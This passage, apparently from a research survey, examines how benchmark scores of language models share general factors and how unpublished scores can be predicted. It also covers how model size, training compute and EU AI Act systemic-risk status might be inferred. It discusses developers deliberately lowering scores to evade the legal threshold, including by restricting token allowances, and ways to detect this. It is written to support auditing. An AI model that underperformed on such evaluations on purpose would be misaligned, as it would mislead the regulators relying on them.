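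Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used PCA on 77 base models, meaning models that have not yet had instruction training. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They then put the components to work. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to the computing power that went into training it, and it needs a separate fit for each model family because some developers get more out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues split the relation into two steps. Within a family f, a model's components S grow with the logarithm of compute:

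S ≈ θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f.

In the second step, the result on a harder task is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the same components, across all model families. The paper calls the two steps together an observational scaling law. The second step suits closed models because an outsider can calculate the components from benchmark scores without knowing the compute. The paper used it to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models.

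Results are less clear-cut for newer and more varied benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, applied PCA to benchmarks created in 2023 or later. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it is close to a plain average. The second component was only slightly larger than would be expected from random data of the same shape. Its weights were positive for tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative for tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

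Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the scores that their single-number index predicted badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to deviate in the opposite direction. Two models with the same index can therefore have different strengths, and knowing who developed a model gives a clue to its strengths.

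### Why the shares differ

Much of the difference comes from which models are in the table. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank in nearly the same order on almost any test. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and such a wide span produces high correlations with other tests that also cover a wide span of models.

A simple calculation shows how much the correlation between two tests can fall when the models are close in ability. If each score is the sum of a general ability with variance 4 and a test-specific part with variance 1, the two tests correlate at 4/5, or 0.80. Suppose that among models released within a few months of each other, the standard deviation of ability is a third as large. The variance of ability is then 4/9, and the correlation falls to 0.44/1.44, or 0.31, though the tests are the same. Most published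 correlations describe the wider range of models, but a regulator comparing this season's leading models is working with the narrower one.

The choice of tests also affects the general factor's share. In Ilić's first version, 19 of the tests were subjects from MMLU, a single multiple-choice exam, so they shared a format and a source. The study started with 60 tests and dropped those on which too many models scored near the guessing rate. Such scores are mostly noise and correlate with little, so removing them raises the general factor's share. In their joint version, Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of the tests covered spatial ability and that this narrowness may have inflated the result. Epoch AI's table included coding, mathematics, video and computer use, so the ranking of models could vary more from test to test.

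Saturated tests lower the share because the remaining differences between models near the ceiling are mostly luck. Very hard tests have the same problem because nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think the ECI probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

Missing scores were rare in the older studies, making up 0.02% of the leaderboard data in Ilić's first version and under 1% of the table Ruan and colleagues used. For its PCA, Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. A filled-in score adds no evidence. If a developer left out a test because its model did badly, the method inserts a score typical of models that otherwise resemble it, which hides the weakness. Filling gaps this way would tend to make the scores look more alike, so it probably doesn't explain why Epoch AI's first component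 is smaller than those in the other studies. Epoch AI's more varied tests and narrower range of dates are likelier reasons.

Many entries on open leaderboards are also adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few original models, which makes a sample look larger than it is (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, *AI Cartography*, 2026). The study with Gignac began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones.

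### How firm the rankings are

A 2026 study by Hardy and colleagues shows that these methods place models in broad groups more reliably than they identify the best one. The study analysed over 4,000 open models, using their answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. The researchers preferred a structure with one general factor, strongly tied to model size, and a separate factor for each benchmark. They then ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for size, tuning method and submitter. The order changed only moderately from the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%.

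The benchmark-specific factors also showed a trade-off that isn't visible in a single overall score. Several kinds of tuning were associated with better instruction-following but worse results on MuSR, a test of reasoning through long stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that the tuning itself may cause some of this, though data on existing models aren't enough to determine whether it does.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) develops a method for putting confidence intervals on models' ranks on each factor, and applies it to 5,055 models and 858 questions. It uses three factors, roughly quantitative reasoning, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. On each factor, the intervals for the five highest-scoring models all included first place. Many intervals covered dozens or hundreds of places. They are somewhat wider than necessary, because in simulations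 they contained all the true ranks every time, and 95% of the time would have been enough. Even so, the data give no good reason to call any one of these models the best.

Their method also allows for missing answers, but the theory assumes every answer is equally likely to be missing. Selective reporting violates that assumption. Both 2026 studies needed question-level results, which outsiders rarely have for closed models.

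### One underlying ability or many separate efforts

These methods show that something makes scores rise together, but they can't identify what this general factor is. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same tables of benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer that improves it gets better results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

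*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size, meaning the number of weights. The thesis analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks and added size to the factor model as a cause of the abilities. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining factors predicted results on left-out tasks better than Ruan and colleagues' method did. This suggests that part of what looks like general ability reflects the developer's choice of size, although larger models may still be more able across the board because they are larger. Outside auditors cannot repeat the analysis for closed models because developers keep the sizes secret.

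The second component is some evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and agent work and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence and gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to buy if every skill improved by itself. It adds that developers might buy such data and still find the benefits spread widely. Early language models, however, improved at many language tasks after training on ordinary web text, with no separate effort for each. The large first component in Ruan and colleagues' base models also fits a shared cause, because those models had not yet been tuned to follow instructions, though that cause could still be size.

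Epoch AI suggests testing the two views with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) comes close to this, using three tests adapted from clinical psychology on ten models. The models had to find the missing piece of a pattern, search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. The results correlated positively with standard benchmarks, as the deep view predicts, but the tests also showed differences that the standard benchmarks missed.

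Models did much worse when the puzzles were presented as images. In one version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when text describing the same situation accompanied them. The format made no significant difference for the human volunteers on that task. No one could have inferred this weakness from a high general score. The study's ten models are too few to decide between the two views, and a positive correlation would also appear in the contingent world if the strongest developers had trained on similar puzzles.

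The dispute matters most to someone trying to judge a skill that nobody has tested. If the deep view is right and the skill behaves like a typical test in the study with Gignac, where the average loading on the general factor was 0.81, the factor explains 66% of the variance between models. The typical prediction error is then √(1 − 0.66), or about 0.59, of the standard deviation among models, so a perfect measure of general ability would remove only about 40% of the uncertainty. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the loading in Ilić's first version was 0.57, and such a measure would remove less than a fifth. Both loadings come from samples with a wide range of abilities, and the prediction would be less useful among models of similar strength.

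If a factor loading depends on what developers chose to work on, even the loading is unreliable. A developer could train a model for a narrow skill that no benchmark covers, and the skill would improve without changing any published score. Another could remove a hazardous subject from the training data, leaving the model weak in that subject while its general index stayed high. An outsider would need to know what the model was trained on to tell these cases apart.

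## Tests of predicting scores that are not public

A researcher can test how well a few factors predict missing scores by hiding some known scores, predicting them from the rest and measuring the error. The usual method for a table with many gaps is matrix completion, which fills the gaps by assuming that a small number of factors produced all the scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports the most extensive such test on current models. The two Microsoft researchers wanted to save developers the cost of running every benchmark, but outside auditors can also use their method, BenchPress, because it needs only public scores.

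### How BenchPress fills a gap

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores from release announcements, system cards, technical reports and leaderboards up to May 2026. Their raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. They kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. The resulting table has 84 models, 47 of them closed, and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells.

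BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), called the logit, which spreads out scores that crowd together near 0 or 100. It then rescales each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, its prediction for model m on benchmark b is

x(m, b) = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂).

The model offset is the difference between the model's average known score and the overall average, and the benchmark offset is calculated the same way for the benchmark. The last term adjusts for the model's particular strengths. It is called a "rank-2" correction because it uses two numbers for the model, u₁ and u₂, and two for the benchmark, v₁ and v₂. The computer finds these numbers by holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it solves for the models', then doing the reverse, and repeating. A penalty on large numbers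 limits the correction where there is little data.

Suppose a model is 0.8 units above average overall, but the correction for a web-search benchmark is −0.3. BenchPress adds the two and predicts 0.5. Suppose also that the benchmark's average logit is 0, which corresponds to a score of 50%, and its standard deviation is 1. The 0.8 offset alone would then give 69%, and the correction lowers this to 62%.

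### The evidence for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number of factors by varying it in a simpler completion method and measuring the error on hidden scores, which was lowest with two factors. Since a model's close relatives in the table might have made its scores easy to predict, they also removed the 17 newest models and predicted the rest of each one's scores from two thirds of them and the older models' scores. Two factors still did best on the logit scale, though one, two and three did about equally well on raw scores.

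Two components accounted for most of the variance in blocks of the table with no gaps. The share was 97.6% for 42 models with scores on the same four benchmarks, and 95.9% for six models with scores on the same 13. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so the second block provides limited evidence about a table with 133 benchmarks.

The first factor tracks general ability, and all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it. The second separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a third factor may appear as the table grows.

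### How close the predictions came

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random part of each model's scores and predicted them from the remaining scores in the table. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, which need nearly complete scores on a fixed set of tests, had a median error of 5.9 points at best on the same table. On an updated table from August 2026, BenchPress had a median error of 4.4 points.

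An error of 4.6 points is small for a table that mixes scores from different sources. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the test harness can shift a score by more than 5. These differences limit the accuracy of any method that ignores them.

For many decisions, knowing which of two models is better matters more than knowing their exact scores. BenchPress ranked pairs of models correctly on a benchmark 83.8% of the time, and 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart. These figures include pairs in which only one of the two scores was hidden. Finding the best models was harder, and the predicted top tenth on a benchmark typically contained 72.4% of the true top tenth.

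GPT-5.5, an ordinary language model, predicted the same hidden scores more accurately than BenchPress, but only when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names and 4.7 without them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest that the names let it draw on models' reputations and perhaps on leaderboard results it had memorised. Memorised results would not help it predict a score that nobody has published.

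### New releases and the zero-error problem

An auditor often has only a few scores for a newly released model. To imitate this, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each model, they revealed one, five or ten of its scores at random and predicted the others using models released before it. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

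These figures make the predictions look more accurate than they were, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores in the table. With ten revealed, the list of errors contains ten zeros and 11 real errors, so the median is the smallest real error. The 0.5 points reported for this model is therefore the error of the best of the 11 predictions, not of a typical one.

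The distortion is milder for models with more scores. The typical model in this test had 34 scores, so revealing ten makes 29% of the errors zero, and the reported median is the 29th percentile of the real errors. If the real errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their median is about 1.8 times as large as the reported one.

| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Automatic zeros for a model with 34 scores | Approximate median error on hidden scores |
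|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 3% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 15% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 29% | 4.6 |

The extra scores still help a great deal, and the corrected error after ten scores is about the same as in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, so the zeros affected it least. Its reported error after ten scores was 5.7 points.

The paper's headline result about choosing which tests to run has the same problem of counting revealed scores as zero error. With only five benchmarks revealed (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), the median error on a model's public scores was 3.93 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked the set of five with the lowest error on this same table, and they say that someone with a different table should choose again. BenchPress could also use the scores of later models when predicting an earlier one, which an auditor looking at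 a new release cannot do.

### Intervals and unreliable predictions

The median error doesn't measure how bad the worse half of the predictions are. To judge that, an auditor needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true score a stated share of the time.

BenchPress builds its intervals from an estimate of how risky each prediction is, r. The estimate is higher when alternative methods disagree about a score or the table holds little data related to it. On scores it can check, BenchPress divides the actual error by r and finds the value q that 90% of these ratios stay below. The 90% interval for a new prediction is then

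predicted score ± q × r.

These intervals were about 27 points wide, so a model with a predicted score of 60% might have a true score anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The 95% intervals were 35 points wide. More data on a benchmark makes its intervals narrower, up to a point. BenchPress's 80% intervals had a median width of 32 points when it had five known scores on a benchmark, and 23 points when it had 20.

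Some predictions were much more accurate than others. The 20% of predictions that BenchPress rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. BenchPress can also express its risk estimate as a trust probability, the chance that a prediction is within a chosen number of points of the true score. Predictions were worse for benchmarks that had few known scores, widely spread scores or no close correlation with another benchmark. They were also worse for models that scored low, had few known scores or did not resemble any other model in the table. An auditor predicting an unusual model's score on a new test would face most of these problems at once.

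The table has one benchmark labelled "Safety", from a set of tests called OLMES, and its scores were unusually hard to infer from those of other benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos matched each benchmark with the one whose scores correlated with it most closely. The median correlation was 0.97. For Safety it was 0.62, the lowest of the 132 benchmarks they could check. Its closest match, a programming test called HumanEval, accounted for only 38% of the variance in Safety scores. Safety also had one of the five lowest weights on the general factor. This is only one benchmark, so other safety tests may be easier to predict.

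The 0.97 is probably too high, because it comes from picking the best match among up to 131 candidates, some of which shared only five models with the target. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, correlated at 0.99 on five leading models, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos say this does not reflect a meaningful relationship.

### Randomly hidden scores and deliberately withheld scores

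The main weakness of these tests for an auditor is that they used only published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of these scores at random, so the hidden ones were on average like the visible ones. A score that a developer withheld because it was poor is not missing at random, so the tests don't show how well BenchPress would predict it.

To illustrate how large the difference could be, suppose that, across all the tests developers run, the differences between a model's true scores and those its other results suggest have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 7 points. The median miss would be 4.7 points, close to that of BenchPress. Now suppose developers withhold every score at least 5 points lower than expected, which is about 24% of them.

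The remaining, published scores are on average 2.8 points higher than expected, so a method fitted to them makes higher predictions. If a researcher then tests the method by hiding some published scores at random, 90% of the hidden scores fall within 7.6 points of their predictions, and the method appears to work well. But the withheld scores are on average 12 points below their predictions, and even the closest is 7.8 points below, so the 90% interval contains none of them. Withholding also makes the test result look better, because it removes the scores that fall furthest below expectations.

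The bias in practice could be much smaller than in the example, because real developers are unlikely to follow such a strict rule and many gaps in the table have innocent causes. For instance, nobody may have run a 2026 benchmark on a 2024 model. BenchPress's published results don't show how large the bias is, partly because they give the size of the errors but not their direction. A method that consistently overestimates withheld scores would be a much bigger problem for a regulator than one that overestimates and underestimates them equally often.

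The share of scores that came from developers also matters, because an independent tester has less reason to leave out a bad result. The paper reports that roughly half the scores come from a source outside the model's own developer, but elsewhere it reports that about four in five come from "the model provider's own materials". These figures are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if the second includes scores that one developer published for a rival's model, but the paper doesn't explain this. When several sources gave a score for the same cell, Zeng and Papailiopoulos preferred the developer's announcement to a leaderboard.

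### A test in which the hidden scores were different

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* comes closer to the problem of withheld scores, although its purpose was to compare ways of estimating capabilities. The thesis left out each of 19 reasoning tasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. It then used the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out task to fit their relationship to those capabilities, and predicted the highest 20%, so the hidden scores differed systematically from the visible ones.

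The thesis compared its method, which treats model size as a cause of capabilities, with a version of Ruan and colleagues' method and with predictions from size alone. The errors below are mean squared errors on a logit-type scale, so they are not in percentage points.

| Method | Error on the lowest 80% | Error on the highest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities with size as a cause | 0.86 | 1.16 |
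| Ruan and colleagues' method | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

All three methods did worse on average on the hidden scores, which were the highest ones. Yet the thesis's own method had a smaller error on the hidden scores than on the lower ones for 13 of the 19 tasks. On a few other tasks its error grew sharply, rising from 0.48 to 4.84 on a logic puzzle called "Web of lies". An auditor who saw only the lower scores could not have predicted this increase from the error on Web of lies, which was among the smallest for those scores.

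The new method's advantage over Ruan and colleagues' method was not statistically significant. The new method had lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but most of the difference in average error came from a single task about sequences of events. Without that task, the average errors would be 0.89 for the new method and 0.99 for Ruan and colleagues'.

The thesis hid the best scores, whereas a developer with something to conceal would usually hide the worst. It therefore provides some evidence that non-random gaps can cause severe errors, but it doesn't measure how severe the errors would be for scores that developers withhold.

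### When a benchmark has no factor of its own

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether a single index of general ability is enough to predict a missing score on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. The data came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models with one harness. This avoids the mixture of harnesses in BenchPress's table. Developers also can't remove a bad result from the Artificial Analysis data.

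Zhu started with 421 model configurations (a model at two reasoning settings counts as two) and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and Zhu used just those rather than filling in missing scores. The results therefore apply to models that Artificial Analysis chose to run on all 12 benchmarks.

The study's structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They didn't, because only one factor was larger than random data of the same shape would produce. The predictive test forecast each economic score from the other 11 benchmarks, for models left out of the fitting. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, with a 95% interval for the reduction in squared error of 0.019 to 0.055.

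Both results can be right because the tests set different standards. A factor has to account for a good deal of shared variation to pass the structural test, while even a small amount of extra information can improve a prediction. An auditor who relied on one index because the structural test found a single factor would lose that information. Zhu found a similar gain for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work.

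The gain from using three factors instead of one also depends on the prediction method. Three factors did better with two linear methods, which had the lowest errors, but worse with two methods based on decision trees. Zhu's original plan didn't specify a method, so the case for three factors is weaker than the interval alone suggests.

Release date and model scale alone explained 46% of the variance in the economic scores, so the predictions would probably explain less of the variance among models released close together.

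Zhu hid one benchmark at a time, so the other three economic tests were still available to help predict it. A developer whose model was bad at office work might publish none of the four scores. Zhu acknowledges that hiding the whole group would be a stricter test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried something similar on their own table, removing all benchmarks in the same category as the one they wanted to predict. They found no detectable rise in error across 43 benchmarks. This suggests that BenchPress can often predict a score without closely related tests, but the evidence again covers only scores that someone had chosen to publish.

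### An experiment on withheld scores

Researchers could measure the effect of selective reporting with existing data. They would take benchmarks that an independent organisation has run on nearly every model. For each model and benchmark, they would note whether the developer had also published a result. They would then predict the independent result using only the developer's other published scores, and record whether the actual result was higher or lower.

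The important comparison is between the benchmarks a developer reported and those it left out. If independent results fall further below the predictions for the omitted benchmarks than for the reported ones, developers are probably leaving out tests on which their models do badly. Using independent results for both groups keeps differences between the developer's and the tester's harnesses from distorting the comparison. BenchPress's released data already record the source of each score, so a first attempt should take fairly little work.

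This design would miss results on private tests, and developers may be less inclined to hide a score that someone else is about to publish. A stronger experiment would need developers' cooperation or a legal requirement. Developers would give a regulator all their results for a set of models, including unpublished ones, and outside researchers would submit predictions before the regulator revealed any results. The regulator could then check how often the researchers' 90% intervals contained the unpublished scores.

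A study with errors as large as BenchPress's would need about 85 scores in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between published and unpublished results. This figure assumes the errors are independent, but errors for the same model tend to be correlated. The study would therefore need more scores, and they would have to come from many models rather than a few large release tables.

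## Estimating size, training compute and legal status from scores

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 allows benchmarks as evidence of these capabilities, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

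Developers of closed models rarely publish a model's size or training compute, so a regulator may want to estimate both from scores. A model's legal classification now has serious consequences because, since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

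The Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July 27, 2026 version of *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But the Commission had not committed to a change by April, when Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months.

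A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about its model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Such a developer may want its model to score badly, contrary to the usual incentive.

### A legal threshold made from benchmark scores

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published an outside proposal for judging a model's capabilities without knowing its training compute. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests that a regulator collect many models' scores on a set of benchmarks and use PCA to weight the benchmarks. The regulator would then compare each new model's weighted total with that of a reference model it considers borderline.

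Their worked example covers 33 models and four tests: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of the mathematics test MATH, and the programming test HumanEval. With each score written as a number from 0 to 1, the total is

2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

GPT-4o is only an illustrative choice of reference. Its total was 0.99, and eight other models scored higher. Mistral Large, at 0.94, would have crossed the threshold with four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond. Sampling error alone could therefore determine the legal status of a model this close to the threshold.

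The full proposal adds small versions of two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, the second of which covers machine-learning engineering. It would also drop any benchmark on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. This rule may remove benchmarks too late. GPQA Diamond, for example, would stay in the set with top scores around 94%, although Anthropic and Epoch AI already consider it saturated. Lowering the assumed maximum to allow for faulty questions would help if the regulator did it in time.

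Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the tests and the reference model every six months. By July 2025 they already thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Each time the regulator raises the score threshold, some older models may fall below it even though their training compute has not changed. A developer might then cite the new threshold to contest the presumption for an older model.

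Developers could also lower their scores deliberately, and the proposal suggests several safeguards:

- The regulator specifies how to run each test and bans training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score.
- It can use hidden questions, statistical checks and reports from whistleblowers to detect cheating.
- If it gets a substantially better result with the method a developer claims to have used, its own result counts.

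Hobbhahn and colleagues add that a low score would hurt a developer's reputation. This probably deters large drops more than small ones, but a model near the line needs only a small drop to fall below it. Qwen2.5-72B, with a total of 1.11, would have fallen below GPT-4o if it had lost four points on GPQA Diamond. The regulator's power to rerun the tests is a stronger safeguard, but it requires access to the model.

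To save the cost of running the full set of tests on weak models, the proposal exempts any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro (an illustrative figure). This exemption would make gaming easier. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on MMLU-Pro and had a total of 2.79. It would have been exempt if it had scored 17 points lower on that test. To get below the GPT-4o line through GPQA Diamond alone, it would have had to lose 55 points there, which would put it below the guessing rate.

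An honest mistake can have the same effect. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came out below Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, because it kept running out of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and call the example a proof of concept. But their test instructions set the prompting style, temperature and number of runs without setting a minimum token allowance, so a developer could cause the same failure on purpose.

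Missing scores also make the formula harder to apply to published release tables. Without GPT-4o's GPQA Diamond score, its total could be anywhere from −0.46 to 2.81, a range too wide to settle its legal status. Hobbhahn and colleagues used PCA to fill a few gaps in their own table. The table gives Llama 2 7B a score of 73% on the hardest MATH problems, slightly above o1-preview's. That score is almost certainly a bad estimate or a data error.

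They also tested what happens when a benchmark is missing for every model. Dropping any one of the four changed the order of about 4% of all pairs of models, and dropping two changed 6% to 10%. These figures cover the whole range from Llama 2 to o3-mini, while legal status depends on the few models near the legal threshold. The test also didn't cover the case where a developer leaves out only its own worst result.

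### Inferring size from what a model remembers

To judge whether a model meets the compute threshold, an outsider first needs some idea of its size. Ordinary scores are a poor guide to size because newer models reason better than older ones of the same size. How well a model recalls obscure facts may be a better guide. A model can't work out the year a little-known museum opened, so it has to store the answer in its parameters (weights). Experiments suggest that each parameter can hold about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge.

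For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. Among 93 open models of known size, the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variance in accuracy, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. An auditor can use this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy, with a 90% band that extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size.

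The estimates for closed models are less reliable than this suggests. An earlier version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the paper's code replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied with estimates from ten combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

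The revised paper uses the simplest scoring rule and estimates a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Only two of the calibration models have more than about a trillion parameters, so estimates above that size are partly extrapolation.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a lower bound on model size instead. Nikolić gave models short fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. Larger models memorize more of these texts. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open models, and every leave-one-out estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. The lower bound for a closed model is either half its estimated size or the size of the largest open calibration model that it clearly outperforms, whichever is higher.

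Both studies give figures for five of the same closed models:

| Model | Li's estimate and 90% band | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1) | 0.43 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 trillion (0.24 to 2.5) | 0.41 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.33 to 3.4) | 0.11 trillion |
| GPT-5.3 | 1.1 trillion (0.33 to 3.4) | 0.22 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.68 to 6.9) | 0.11 trillion |

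The figures are compatible, since a lower bound can be far below the true size. But the bounds add little information, because only the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is higher than the bottom of Li's band. The two methods also rank the models very differently. GPT-4.1, for example, has the highest estimate in Li's column but shares the lowest bound in Nikolić's.

Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Li's scoring treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a cautious model looks smaller than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at the fifth level of obscurity, compared with 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4's overall accuracy was 21.5 points lower, which would make it look about 22 times smaller on Li's scale. The two methods also disagree about the direction of change from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on Li's questions fell by seven points, while Nikolić's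 lower bound rose from 35 to 49 billion parameters.

Many current models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. Li found that factual recall follows these models' total size more closely than their active size (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Nikolić calibrated only on models that use all their parameters for every token, and the resulting bounds for mixture-of-experts models are often very low, such as 111 billion parameters for a model with a trillion.

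Nikolić checked 16 lower bounds on the size of open mixture-of-experts models, and all 16 were below the true size. One was correct only because the method halves its estimate as a safety margin. The method estimated that WizardLM-2 has 302 billion parameters, which gave a bound of 151 billion, and the true size is 176 billion.

Both methods need query access and specially designed questions, and Nikolić's takes 123,000 prompts per model. Li tested whether published scores could replace the factual questions by comparing the two on the same open models. Size accounted for 69% of the variance in MMLU-Pro scores and 52% in GPQA Diamond scores, compared with about 90% for the factual questions. At a fixed size, GPQA Diamond scores also rose by about two points a month. For SimpleQA, a published test of short factual questions, size accounted for 90% of the variance, but Li could find scores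 for only ten open models of known size.

### From size to training compute

Suppose an outsider did know a model's size. A common approximation for the compute needed to train it is

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. With 30 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. It would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so an auditor can't determine its legal status from its size alone.

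In practice the outsider knows even less, because factual recall indicates total parameters, while the formula uses active ones. The open model Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, or 4%, and one version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 uses 47 billion of 300 billion, or 16%. If Li's method puts a closed model at one trillion parameters and the model trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training compute could be anywhere from 1.5 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵. That range allows for any true size in Li's band and any active share from 4% to 16%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the threshold is well inside the range.

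Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) report in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that developers get different results from the same training compute. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, and separated the effect of compute on MMLU-Pro scores from the effects of release date and developer. The differences between developers make it harder for an outsider to estimate compute directly from a benchmark score, without estimating size first.

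They express each developer's advantage as how many times as much compute small developers would need to get the same score. Among the companies they discuss, this ranged from 2.3 times for DeepSeek to 60.5 times for Microsoft. By their formula, if a typical DeepSeek model scored 50% after correcting for guessing, a typical Microsoft model with the same compute and release period would score about 76%.

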